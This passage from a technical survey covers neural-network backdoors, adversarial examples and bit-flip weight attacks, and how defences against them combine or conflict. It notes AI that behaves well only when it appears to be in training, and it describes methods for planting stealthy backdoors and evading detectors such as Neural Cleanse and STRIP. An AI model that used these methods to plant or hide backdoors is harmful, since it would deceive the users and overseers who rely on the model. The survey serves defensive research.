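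The game favours the defender in one respect, because the trigger is chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues were motivated by a comparison between backdoors and an AI system that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. They note that nothing guarantees a random trigger in that case either. However, developers can examine the whole training process, which might make detection easier.

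### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Backdoors also have a legitimate use as watermarks. A model's owner can send triggered inputs to a suspected copy and see whether it gives the planted answers. A defence that neutralises all triggers would also erase these watermarks.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every classification task in their framework allows at least one of three things:

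- **A watermark.** The owner can produce an accurate model and a set of inputs that look like ordinary data. Someone who has the model but limited computing power gets too many of them wrong, whereas someone who trains a separate model with enough resources can answer them correctly.
- **An adversarial defence.** The defender can train an accurate model and either answer the attacker's inputs correctly or recognise that they are an attack, without raising alarms on ordinary data.
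- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can produce inputs that look like ordinary data and fool every defender with a given amount of computing power.

A rough argument shows why the third possibility, a transferable attack, is needed. If no defence exists, an attacker can find, for any given model, normal-looking inputs that it answers incorrectly. If a separately trained model can answer them correctly, they could serve as a watermark for the first model. If no model within the budget can, they are a transferable attack.

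Głuch and colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to construct a task with a transferable attack. The attacker needs less computing power than the defender. They also proved that any task with such an attack must be complex enough to provide a cryptographic tool. Tasks with a bounded VC dimension always allow a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and some of these tasks allow both a defence and a watermark.

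The theorem also suggests how much computation a defender should plan for. If a defence exists and the attacker can run T steps of computation, a defender who can run about T² steps can construct one. Against an attacker with a million steps, the defender would need about a trillion, so this guidance is of limited practical use against a well-funded attacker.

### Ordinary poisoned data

The cryptographic backdoors require an attacker who edits the model or controls its random numbers, so the proofs do not show that BadNets, WaNet or any other backdoor from poisoned data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attacks through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, given how well filters such as spectral signatures work. If a practical detector misses a backdoor from poisoned data, a better detector may still find it.

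*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a stronger result for attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If training on labelled examples teaches a model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

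Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's and the defender's models on new inputs for Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would score 50%.

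| Triggers in the training data | Simple rule, attacker / defender | Hard rule, attacker / defender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% / 48% | 50% / 49% |
| 100 | 58% / 57% | 51% / 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% / 76% | 49% / 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% / 91% | 51% / 48% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model classified 85% of its training examples correctly but had only memorised them. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, the defender's accuracy was nearly the same as the attacker's.

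The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and getting these may be the hardest part. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the infected model's response. This worked when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but took more examples when it required three to eight pieces together. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only learning the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

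## Attacks that combine inputs, weights and training data

An attacker can give a model a backdoor by poisoning its training data or by flipping bits in its weights. In the small classifier, poisoned data pushed the third weight to −5, so every input with a 1 in the third coordinate went to class B. Flipping one bit can create a similar backdoor in a clean copy, whose third weight is 0, or 00000000 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 10000000, which is −128, so with a step of 1/32 the weight becomes −4. The clean input (1, 1, 0) still scores 1, but the triggered input (1, 1, 1) now scores −3.

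The two infected classifiers behave almost identically but need different defences. A filter for poisoned data could catch the first attack but not the second, which left the training data clean. Checking the weights against a reference hash reveals only the second attack, because the first happened before the developer computed that hash. Several attacks exploit such gaps by combining methods that researchers usually study separately.

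### Optimising the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who supplies the model and later also changes the input. To make an image x receive the label t, the attacker solves

min over θ′ close to θ of [ min over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ′, x′, t) ].

Here "close" means the altered model must agree with the original on nearly all other inputs. The attack alternates between changing the image by projected gradient descent and retraining the model on the original data mixed with copies of the changed image. It usually converges in fewer than 20 rounds.

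An attack can be discovered if the changed image looks different or if the changed model mislabels other inputs. Pang and colleagues found that accepting a little more of one effect can greatly reduce the other. On traffic signs, 5% of the input change that a pure adversarial attack needs cut the errors on other inputs by more than 48%. That reduction is small in absolute terms, since changing the model alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. It is more worrying that combining the two changes makes the attack stronger. On photographs of skin lesions, the wrong label got a probability of about 25% with a fifth of the usual input change, about 40% with a fifth of the usual model damage, and over 80% with both.

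To make a model misclassify an unchanged image, the attacker has to bend the decision boundary around it, and any other input inside the bend changes label too. Pang and colleagues treat the bend as a shallow cap of a sphere. If the attacker moves the image a tenth of the way towards the boundary, the cap can be a tenth lower, which removes 19% of its volume in three dimensions and about 93% in 50 dimensions.

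Adversarial retraining did not stop the joint attack. On the skin lesion images, the retrained models held projected gradient descent to a success rate below 40%, even with pixel changes of up to 0.03, but the joint attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time with changes of 0.001. Detectors that examine only the input or only the model also did poorly, because the attacker can change one less by changing the other more. On a subset of ImageNet, larger input changes raised one input detector's success from 17% to 53% but lowered the model detector's from 63% to 44%.

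Pang and colleagues then optimised a backdoor to evade both Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, and STRIP, which blends an input with clean images and looks for predictions that stay too certain. As a countermeasure, they combined the two detectors:

1. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger, and the defender adds it to a clean image.
2. The defender blends this image with the incoming one in varying proportions.
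3. If the incoming image has a trigger too, some trigger dominates every blend, so the model's certainty hardly varies.

This raised the detection score by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the ordinary version of the backdoor, the combination did worse than STRIP alone.

### A trigger that switches off robustness

In *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and colleagues present AdvTrojan, an attack that works only when the input contains both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation. Suppose, for example, that the small classifier's third weight is −0.8 and the perturbation budget is 0.2. The trigger alone gives (1, 1, 1), which scores 0.2, and the perturbation alone gives (0.8, 1.2, 0.2), which scores 0.24, so both inputs stay in class A. The trigger and perturbation together give (0.8, 1.2, 1), which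 scores −0.4 and moves to class B.

In a deep network, the infected model resists adversarial examples like an adversarially trained model unless the trigger is present, which makes it as fragile as an undefended one. The attacker first trains an ordinary model and records its outputs on triggered images, with and without adversarial perturbations. The attacker then trains the infected model adversarially, except that the recorded outputs serve as labels for the triggered images. The infected model thus learns to copy the ordinary model's mistakes whenever the trigger is present.

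The table shows the infected model's accuracy.

| Input | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Perturbation only | 90.79% | 69.80% | 39.82% |
| Trigger and perturbation | 1.27% | 2.49% | 0.27% |
| Trigger and a perturbation made on another model | 10.76% | 7.73% | 1.37% |

The trigger alone did not change accuracy, so a buyer who measured clean and robust accuracy would see a normal robust model. Liu and colleagues call this apparent robustness "fake robustness".

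Neural Cleanse missed 84% of the attacked inputs on MNIST, 88% on Fashion-MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10. STRIP, set to reject 2% of clean inputs, missed 80%, 93% and 100% on the same datasets. These failures are not very surprising, because both methods look for a trigger that pushes images towards one label. In this attack, the perturbation determines the label, and the trigger alone does not push images towards any. The combined detector by Pang and colleagues missed every attacked input on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to search for patterns that make images vulnerable to perturbations, but the adapted version flagged no class.

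They report that a certificate based on random noise also failed, and that almost all the attacked inputs it certified were misclassified. But the certificate covered only changes of Euclidean length up to 0.4, and a perturbation of 0.3 per pixel on an MNIST image can have a length of 8.4. The attack exceeded this limit, so it did not disprove the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues did not test any backdoor repair methods. Repairs that fine-tune a model on adversarial examples rely on the perturbations activating the backdoor. Their backdoored model already resists perturbations of clean images, so a search for adversarial examples starting from those images might never activate the backdoor.

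### Small changes to every weight

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a finished model by adjusting its weights. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, ran projected gradient descent on the weights, changing each by at most ε. Their loss function trains the model to give the attacker's label on triggered inputs and the original model's answers on all others. The attacker needs the training data but does not alter the copy the developer used.

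On CIFAR-10, with a 5 × 5 black patch as the trigger, ε = 0.005 gave a success rate of 90.62% on a ResNet-20 and 99.92% on a ResNet-56. Clean accuracy fell from 91.48% to 87.27% on the ResNet-20 and from 93.27% to 91.95% on the ResNet-56. With ε = 0.01, the success rate on the ResNet-20 rose to 99.78% and its clean accuracy fell less. On text classifiers, ε = 0.01 gave success rates of at least 92%.

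Garg and colleagues tested no defences. They suggest that an owner might mistake the changes to the weights for rounding errors from a conversion between number formats. To tell the two apart, a user who converts the weights needs a new reference hash made from a trusted copy. Training against weight perturbations might not help much, because at ε = 0.005 the ResNet-20's weights moved by 4.2% of their overall length, over eight times the 0.5% per layer used in adversarial weight perturbation.

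### A backdoor from one flipped bit

Rowhammer cannot nudge every weight slightly, but it can change a few weights by a large amount. Early backdoor attacks of this type needed many flips. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed only one, in models with 32-bit floating-point weights. Their attack, OneFlip, chooses the bit first and then designs a trigger to suit it:

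1. The attacker picks a weight in the last layer that one flip raises moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. Flipping the top exponent bit instead would raise it to about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and ruin the model.
2. The attacker searches for a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding this weight. If the activation rises from 0.1 to 10, the altered weight adds 15 to the target label's score.
3. Once the model is running, the attacker flips the bit and submits inputs with the trigger.

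Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06%. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone succeeded 14.26% of the time, and the flip alone succeeded 10.24% of the time, which is about the rate of random guessing. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports a similar one-flip attack on quantised models that succeeded 98.9% of the time on average.

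If an attacker adds a backdoor by changing the weights of a deployed model, data filters can't detect it because the training data is clean, and a scan before deployment happens before the backdoor exists. Li and colleagues note that periodic checks of a running model also leave time for an attack between checks. A checksum such as RADAR, which runs whenever the processor fetches weights, would remove this delay, but its designers built it for 8-bit weights.

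Retraining gives partial protection, because the attacker no longer knows the exact weights. After one to five epochs of retraining on CIFAR-10, the prepared combinations of bit and trigger succeeded only about 13% of the time on average. The best combination still succeeded over 99% of the time, though an attacker who cannot see the new weights would have to find it by trial. Li and colleagues concede that input filters may catch the trigger, but they did not test any.

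### What happens in real memory

*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OneFlip attack on three memory modules. Hammering a row also flips bits the attacker did not choose. On the two modules with the most vulnerable cells, OneFlip's success rate on a ResNet-20 fell to 83.2% and 66.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.21% to 77.7% and 64.2%, which an owner would probably notice.

Their own attack uses the unwanted flips. The attacker first maps which bits flip on the target machine, then places each page of weights where the combined effect of the flips strengthens the backdoor. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules, and the ResNet-20's accuracy on clean inputs was about 85%. The changes exist only in memory, so reloading the model from disk removes the backdoor until the next attack, and an auditor who does this examines a clean copy.

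As a defence, Roy and colleagues kept the weights out of memory pages with known weak cells. This removed the backdoor and returned clean accuracy to 91%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 95% to 62% in the 8-bit model and from 90% to 49% in the floating-point model. The trigger, a 10 × 10 patch on a 32 × 32 image, also works as an adversarial example and fools untouched models at those same rates of 62% and 49%. Stopping the remaining attacks would require a defence at the input. Avoiding pages with weak cells can also rule out much of the memory, since they made up between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages on these modules.

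*Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues) plants a backdoor by flipping bits with only partial knowledge of the model. Ahmed (2024) notes that earlier attacks mainly corrupted the last layer. *Deep-TROJ*, the attack in that paper, instead flips bits in the table that records where each block of memory is, so the model reads a different block of weights. The original block may still be intact, so a weight check has to cover the weights that the model actually reads.

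### Separating the route from the behaviour

A defender needs to consider separately how an attack reaches the model and how the model behaves afterwards, because a known route can have a new effect. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) used Rowhammer during training to flip bits in the network's intermediate values and plant a backdoor. Neither data filters nor a hash made after training would reveal the backdoor.

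A hardware fault can also replace the trigger in the input. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), the attacker plants the backdoor before deployment and activates it with a physical fault while the model runs, so an input filter may have no trigger to find. Abbasi and colleagues describe "high-risk" models, which an attacker prepares during training so that a single bit flip later activates the attack. Li and colleagues note that this flip changes the answer for only one chosen input.

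ROBBIN uses "inference-time backdoor" to mean altered weights, whereas *STAR* (2026), which studies language models, uses it to mean a malicious prompt given to a model with intact weights. Checking the weights therefore helps only against the first kind of attack.

The next table lists what researchers tested against the main attacks, and which other defences should work given how the attacks operate.

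| Attack | Defences that failed or fell short | Defences that still help | Combined defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimisation, Pang and colleagues | Adversarial retraining, separate input and model detectors | Detectors catch some attacks | Neural Cleanse with STRIP, slight gain |
| AdvTrojan | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, a noise certificate outside its budget | None shown | Neural Cleanse with STRIP, missed everything |
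| Small weight changes, Garg and colleagues | None tested | A trusted hash should work | None |
| OneFlip | Retraining, against the best prepared trigger | A weight check after the flip should work, input filters may | None |
| ROBBIN | Audits of a reloaded copy cannot see it | Avoiding weak memory removes the backdoor but not the trigger's own effect | None |

A defence can cover several attack routes by looking for a trace they share. A backdoored model that sends triggered inputs to one label often has unusual weights or biases for that label in its last layer. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan for these anomalies that takes about a millisecond and requires no images. In the paper's largest test, the scan caught 97.22% of 4,320 infected models and wrongly flagged 4.19% of clean ones. In a separate test, it caught all 40 models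 with backdoors from bit flips.

An attacker can avoid leaving the shared trace. Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who takes the last layer from a clean model and keeps it fixed while training the backdoor into the earlier layers. The scan then caught only 11.7% of infected models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. This method also lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success by 8 to 9 points.

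## Combining defences in one system

No single defence stops every attack, so a developer who wants protection against all three kinds has to use several on the same model. Some of these defences weaken each other.

### What each mechanism covers

The table summarises the results so far. "Tested and works within its budget" means experiments or a proof support the defence against attacks of the size its designers planned for. "Partial" means the defence stops only some attacks or fails against an informed attacker. "Can harm" means at least one experiment found that the defence reduced protection against that attack. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how the mechanism works and have not been tested directly.

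| Mechanism | Adversarial examples | Backdoors | Weight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on inputs | Tested and works within its budget | Can harm | Can harm |
| Training on flipped bits | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Tested and works within its budget |
| Backdoor repair with adversarial perturbations | Partial | Partial | No effect (inferred) |
| Pruning suspicious neurons | Can harm | Partial | No effect (inferred) |
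| Filtering the training data | No effect (inferred) | Partial | No effect (inferred) |
| Detecting or cleaning suspicious inputs | Partial | Partial | Partial (inferred) |
| Checking weights against a reference | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Tested and works within its budget |
| Decoys, a separate one for each attack | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Noise on the input, followed by a vote | Tested and works within its budget | Partial (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
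| Voting among models trained on separate data | No effect (inferred) | Tested and works within its budget | Partial (inferred) |

No mechanism in the table works reliably against more than one type of attack. Adversarial training varies the most across attack types, because it can strengthen a backdoor when its perturbations leave the trigger intact. Its entry for weight attacks is less certain because it rests only on a small MNIST experiment by Tsai and colleagues, which did not use bit flips.

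Weight checks are almost certain to detect altered weights, but they detect nothing else. Input detectors and cleaners cover the widest range of attacks, but attackers who know how these defences work have defeated many of them.

### Defences that weaken each other

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 models to test what happens when a developer applies two protections at once. They count a pair as conflicting if combining the two reduces performance too much compared with using each alone. Their limits were a loss of 10 percentage points in clean or robust accuracy, or 30 points in the share of watermark images that the model recognises.

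In these experiments, the owner embeds the watermark by making the model memorise 100 randomly labelled images from an unrelated dataset. Adding this watermark to adversarial training reduced robust accuracy from 69% to 51% on Fashion-MNIST and from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10, while the watermark survived. The test attack was probably weak, because the 82% is higher than the RobustBench record even though the perturbation budget was larger. The drop is still informative because both models faced the same attack. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled images create regions near the ordinary data where an attacker can easily cause a misclassification.

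Differentially private training caused the opposite problem. It weakened the watermark, because this kind of watermark depends on a few unusual examples having a large influence. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on the watermark images fell from 97% to 12%, close to random guessing. Limiting the influence of individual examples harms the owner's watermark, but it also makes private training useful against an attacker's poisoned examples.

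Another pairing combined dataset marking with adversarial training. The owner slightly perturbed 10% of the dataset's images so that any model trained on them would show a measurable difference in loss. Adversarial training erased this mark almost completely, because it teaches a model to ignore perturbations like those used for marking. Robust accuracy hardly changed.

Szyller and Asokan tried weaker settings for each protection and found no acceptable balance. They also applied private training only to the ordinary data and trained the watermark separately. This restored the watermark on the two easier datasets and raised it to 67% on CIFAR-10, but it is debatable whether the model still counts as private. The same separation helped little with adversarial training.

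Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023), in *Elevating Defenses*, reduced the conflict between watermarking and adversarial training by replacing the unrelated images used in older watermarks with adversarial examples made from the training data. They used a perturbation budget of 0.3 for the watermark and 0.15 for adversarial training so that the model could distinguish the two. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 57.8% for the older kind of watermark and 71.0% for no watermark. The choice of images therefore caused part of the conflict, although the new design did not remove it entirely.

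A trapdoor decoy is also a backdoor that the defender plants, so it might reduce the benefit of adversarial training or fade under private training. Neither paper tested trapdoors.

### Predicting which defences conflict

Testing every pair of defences takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for rules that predict which pairs will conflict. In a survey, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) traced many side effects of defences to overfitting and memorisation. They list factors that influence both, including the amount of training data, the number of rare classes, the model's capacity and the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary.

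A developer can check whether a defence and an attack benefit from the same factor. For example, adversarial training works better in a larger network, but a larger network also memorises poisoned examples more easily, so enlarging a model to make it more robust may also make backdoors easier to plant. Rare classes cause a similar difficulty for data filters. An attacker can hide poisoned images in these classes, and a filter that removes unusual images there also removes genuine ones that the model needs. Duddu and colleagues used a framework of such factors to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and confirmed both by experiment. But a shared factor shows only the likely direction of an effect, not its size.

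*Def\Con*, a method for choosing compatible defences, gives a yes-or-no answer. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, built it around two causes of conflict. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on, as when a backdoor repair deletes the owner's watermark. Or it may overwrite the changes that the earlier defence made. The method divides defences into those applied before, during and after training, and checks each pair as follows:

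1. If both defences act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one makes a global change, meaning that it alters the whole model or every training example. A local change, such as adding a few watermarked images, causes no conflict.
2. If they act at different stages, they conflict when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes.
3. All other pairs are compatible.

For three or more defences, the method checks them pair by pair and tries different orders within a stage.

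*Def\Con* correctly predicted whether two defences were compatible for seven of eight pairs with known results. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new pairs on Fashion-MNIST and on UTKFace, where the task was to tell whether a person is under 30. The method was right about 27 of them, or 28 after the researchers found settings that made one of the conflicting pairs compatible. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 90% on the known pairs and 86% on the new ones, where guessing would score 50%. A simpler rule, which allows any two defences that act at different stages, scored 40% and 36%.

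That is a clear improvement, but the evidence on conflicts is narrow. Only seven of the 30 new pairs conflicted, and in all five that *Def\Con* caught, a backdoor defence removed a watermark that had been applied before it.

One of the two conflicts it missed, between adversarial training and pruning, is the most important for a comprehensive defence. When Duddu and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained model to remove a backdoor, robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37.4% to zero on UTKFace. Clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.4% on Fashion-MNIST and from 73.4% to 80.3% on UTKFace, almost exactly the levels of an undefended model. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have thought that pruning had improved the model. After pruning, the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST still worked 79.7% of the time.

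*Def\Con* predicted no conflict because adversarial training does not rely on any weakness that pruning removes. Pruning overwrites changes to the whole model, but the method checks for overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage. Extending that check to later stages would catch this case, though it might reject pairs that work. Changing the pruning threshold and the strength of adversarial training did not help. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor and the model's robustness depend on some of the same weights.

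The *Def\Con* experiments left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including adversarial training with fine-tuning against backdoors. *Def\Con* predicts that this pair will conflict, but the Progressive Unified Defense alternates similar steps and reports gains against both backdoors and adversarial examples. All five combinations of three defences tested for *Def\Con* worked, but none included both adversarial training and a backdoor defence. These experiments also left out weight attacks.

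### The cost of stacking

Even compatible defences can reject more clean inputs together than any one of them does alone. Suppose a system uses three detectors, one for each kind of attack, and each wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs. If their errors are independent, a clean input passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the system rejects 14.3% of clean inputs. If the detectors tend to reject the same clean inputs, the figure is lower, but it can't fall below 5%.

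To bring the total false-alarm rate back to 5%, the developer would have to set each detector's rate to about 1.7%, which lets more attacks through. Keeping each detector at 5% but rejecting an input only when at least two of the three flag it would reduce false alarms to 0.7%. However, the system would then miss attacks that only one detector can recognise, which are the attacks specialised detectors are meant to catch.

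False alarms are more of a problem because attacks are usually rare. If 10,000 inputs included ten attacks, three detectors that caught every attack but had these false-alarm rates would raise about 1,430 alarms, of which fewer than 1% would be genuine. Someone then has to review the rejected inputs, or the system has to act without an answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out that an attacker could repeatedly trigger a system's safe fallback to deny service to its users.

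### One classifier through five stages

Suppose a company buys labelled photographs from a supplier and trains a traffic-sign classifier for cars on them. Its own staff have also taken ten photographs of each sign. The following plan uses defences from earlier sections, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

Before training, the company records a hash of every file and then looks for poisoned images. It trains a temporary network in the ordinary way, not adversarially, because older filters did badly on adversarially trained networks. It then compares the gradients of the supplier's images with those of its own staff photographs, as Yuan and colleagues did. This method depends on the staff photographs being clean and the poisoned images having unusual gradients. The next stage receives a smaller dataset that probably still contains a few poisoned images.

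During training, the company uses adversarial training that both moves pixels and changes their values, because Gao and colleagues found that the combination disrupted patches as well as faint patterns. It also clips the weights to limit the damage from bit flips. The company assumes that attackers stay within the perturbation budget and that the training perturbations disrupt any remaining trigger. If the second assumption is wrong, the model that enters the next stage is robust but has a stronger backdoor than ordinary training would have produced.

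After training, the company searches for that backdoor by trigger inversion, which worked better on adversarially trained models in tests by Weng and colleagues. If one label looks suspicious, the company fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples instead of pruning it. The search can find the trigger only if the method can represent it, and the repair needs enough clean images. Ten per class may be too few, so the company might have to take more photographs. After the repair, it measures clean and robust accuracy again, since either may have fallen.

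For deployment, the company converts the weights to 8-bit integers, repeats its measurements and then signs a hash of the converted weights. Each car checks the whole model at startup and uses fast checksums while driving. These checks assume that the attacker can't take over the car's operating system or replace the reference values. The weights that the company tested will pass the checks even if they contain a backdoor that its tests missed.

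At prediction time, a detector compares each image's hidden activations with those of clean images that have the same label. The company has to set the detector's threshold using the final model, since adversarial training, repair and conversion all change the activations. The detector relies on malicious inputs being outliers. When the detector rejects an image, the car could use the speed limit from its map instead.

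A hybrid attack that plants a backdoor by flipping bits in the car would bypass the first three stages, so only the weight checks and the input detector could stop it.

### Limiting the effect of an attack

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* separates the route of an attack from the expensive computation it causes. The route determines which defences can detect the attack, and the computation determines which controls can limit it. For example, an attacker can use a malicious prompt, poisoned training data or a few bit flips to make a language model generate text without stopping. A limit on generated tokens, enforced outside the model, stops the output in all three cases, even though input filters can't detect the bit flips.

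It matters where in the system such a limit applies. In one test, capping an object detector at ten reported objects reduced its output under four attacks from 152–300 objects to 6–8. But the cap applied after the slow step of comparing candidate objects, so the test did not show that it reduced the delay. The cap would also discard real objects in a crowded street. *TrackShield*, a defence for object tracking, instead limits how many objects enter the slow step. It cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds. With a different tracker, most of the delay arose before the protected step, and the limit did not reduce that part.

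Limiting each stage separately does not limit the whole system, because an attacker can stay just below every limit and still cause a large total delay. The survey found no defence whose developers had shown that it bounds the end-to-end delay.

A similar approach could reduce the harm from wrong labels, although labels have no equivalent of a token limit. For example, if a single sign reading would make a car accelerate but contradicts its map, the car could ignore the reading. This rule would apply whether the error came from a sticker on the sign, a backdoor or a flipped bit. It would not make the classifier more accurate, and it would sometimes override a correct reading.

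The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups its guidance on mitigations by type of attack. The March 2025 edition lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main approaches to adversarial examples. For backdoors, it discusses cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, and inspecting and repairing models. NIST warns that these methods have limits and that organisations will often have to accept trade-offs between accuracy, robustness and other goals. The guidance does not offer a tested combination of defences against all the attacks.

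### Testing the whole system

Existing benchmarks mostly cover one kind of attack each. RobustBench covers only adversarial examples, BackdoorBench covers only backdoors, and TrojanZoo covers backdoors in image models. None of the three tests a model against adversarial examples, backdoors and bit flips together.

Even when a defence targets only one family of attacks, the tests are often too easy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. About 73% of the defences were evaluated only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running time. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training, and less than 1% cover every stage.

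The researchers ran over 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks and four network architectures. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which acts before training, removed the backdoors and kept the model useful, with a clean accuracy of about 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was only about 12%, so a developer could not have predicted its performance on one dataset from its performance on the other.

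Some defences reduced accuracy even on clean data. On clean CIFAR-100 data, accuracy averaged 39.6% with the repair method I-BAU and 82.4% with BadExpert, a detector that preserved accuracy but barely reduced the attacks' success. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might give better results. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has little to guide that tuning, and attack success also varied widely between repeated runs of the same defence.

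A convincing test of a comprehensive defence would need to report at least the following:

- All results for the same final model, so that one version does not supply the robust accuracy and another the low backdoor success rate.
- The budget for each attack: the size and norm of input changes, the poisoning rate and type of trigger, and the number of bit flips and the number format of the weights.
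- Clean accuracy, robust accuracy, accuracy on triggered images and accuracy after bit flips, together with the success rates of attacks that aim for a particular label.
- The share of clean inputs that the whole system rejects, and the time and memory it needs, including when there is no attack.
- Results with each defence alone and with each one removed from the full system, which would reveal conflicts like the one between pruning and adversarial training.
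- Attacks used separately and together, by an attacker who knows the whole system.

The last requirement is stricter than testing each defence against its own adaptive attack. Only a test of the complete system would expose an attack like the one by Pang and colleagues, which can change the input less by changing the model more, or the reverse.

Such a test is large but feasible for a small model. With five defences, a researcher could compare the undefended model, each defence alone, the full system and the full system without each defence, which makes 12 configurations. Three attacks, each present or absent, give eight conditions, so there are 96 combinations before any repeats or changes of budget. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for backdoors alone, so researchers would probably have to start with small networks and then check the most promising combinations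 on ImageNet.
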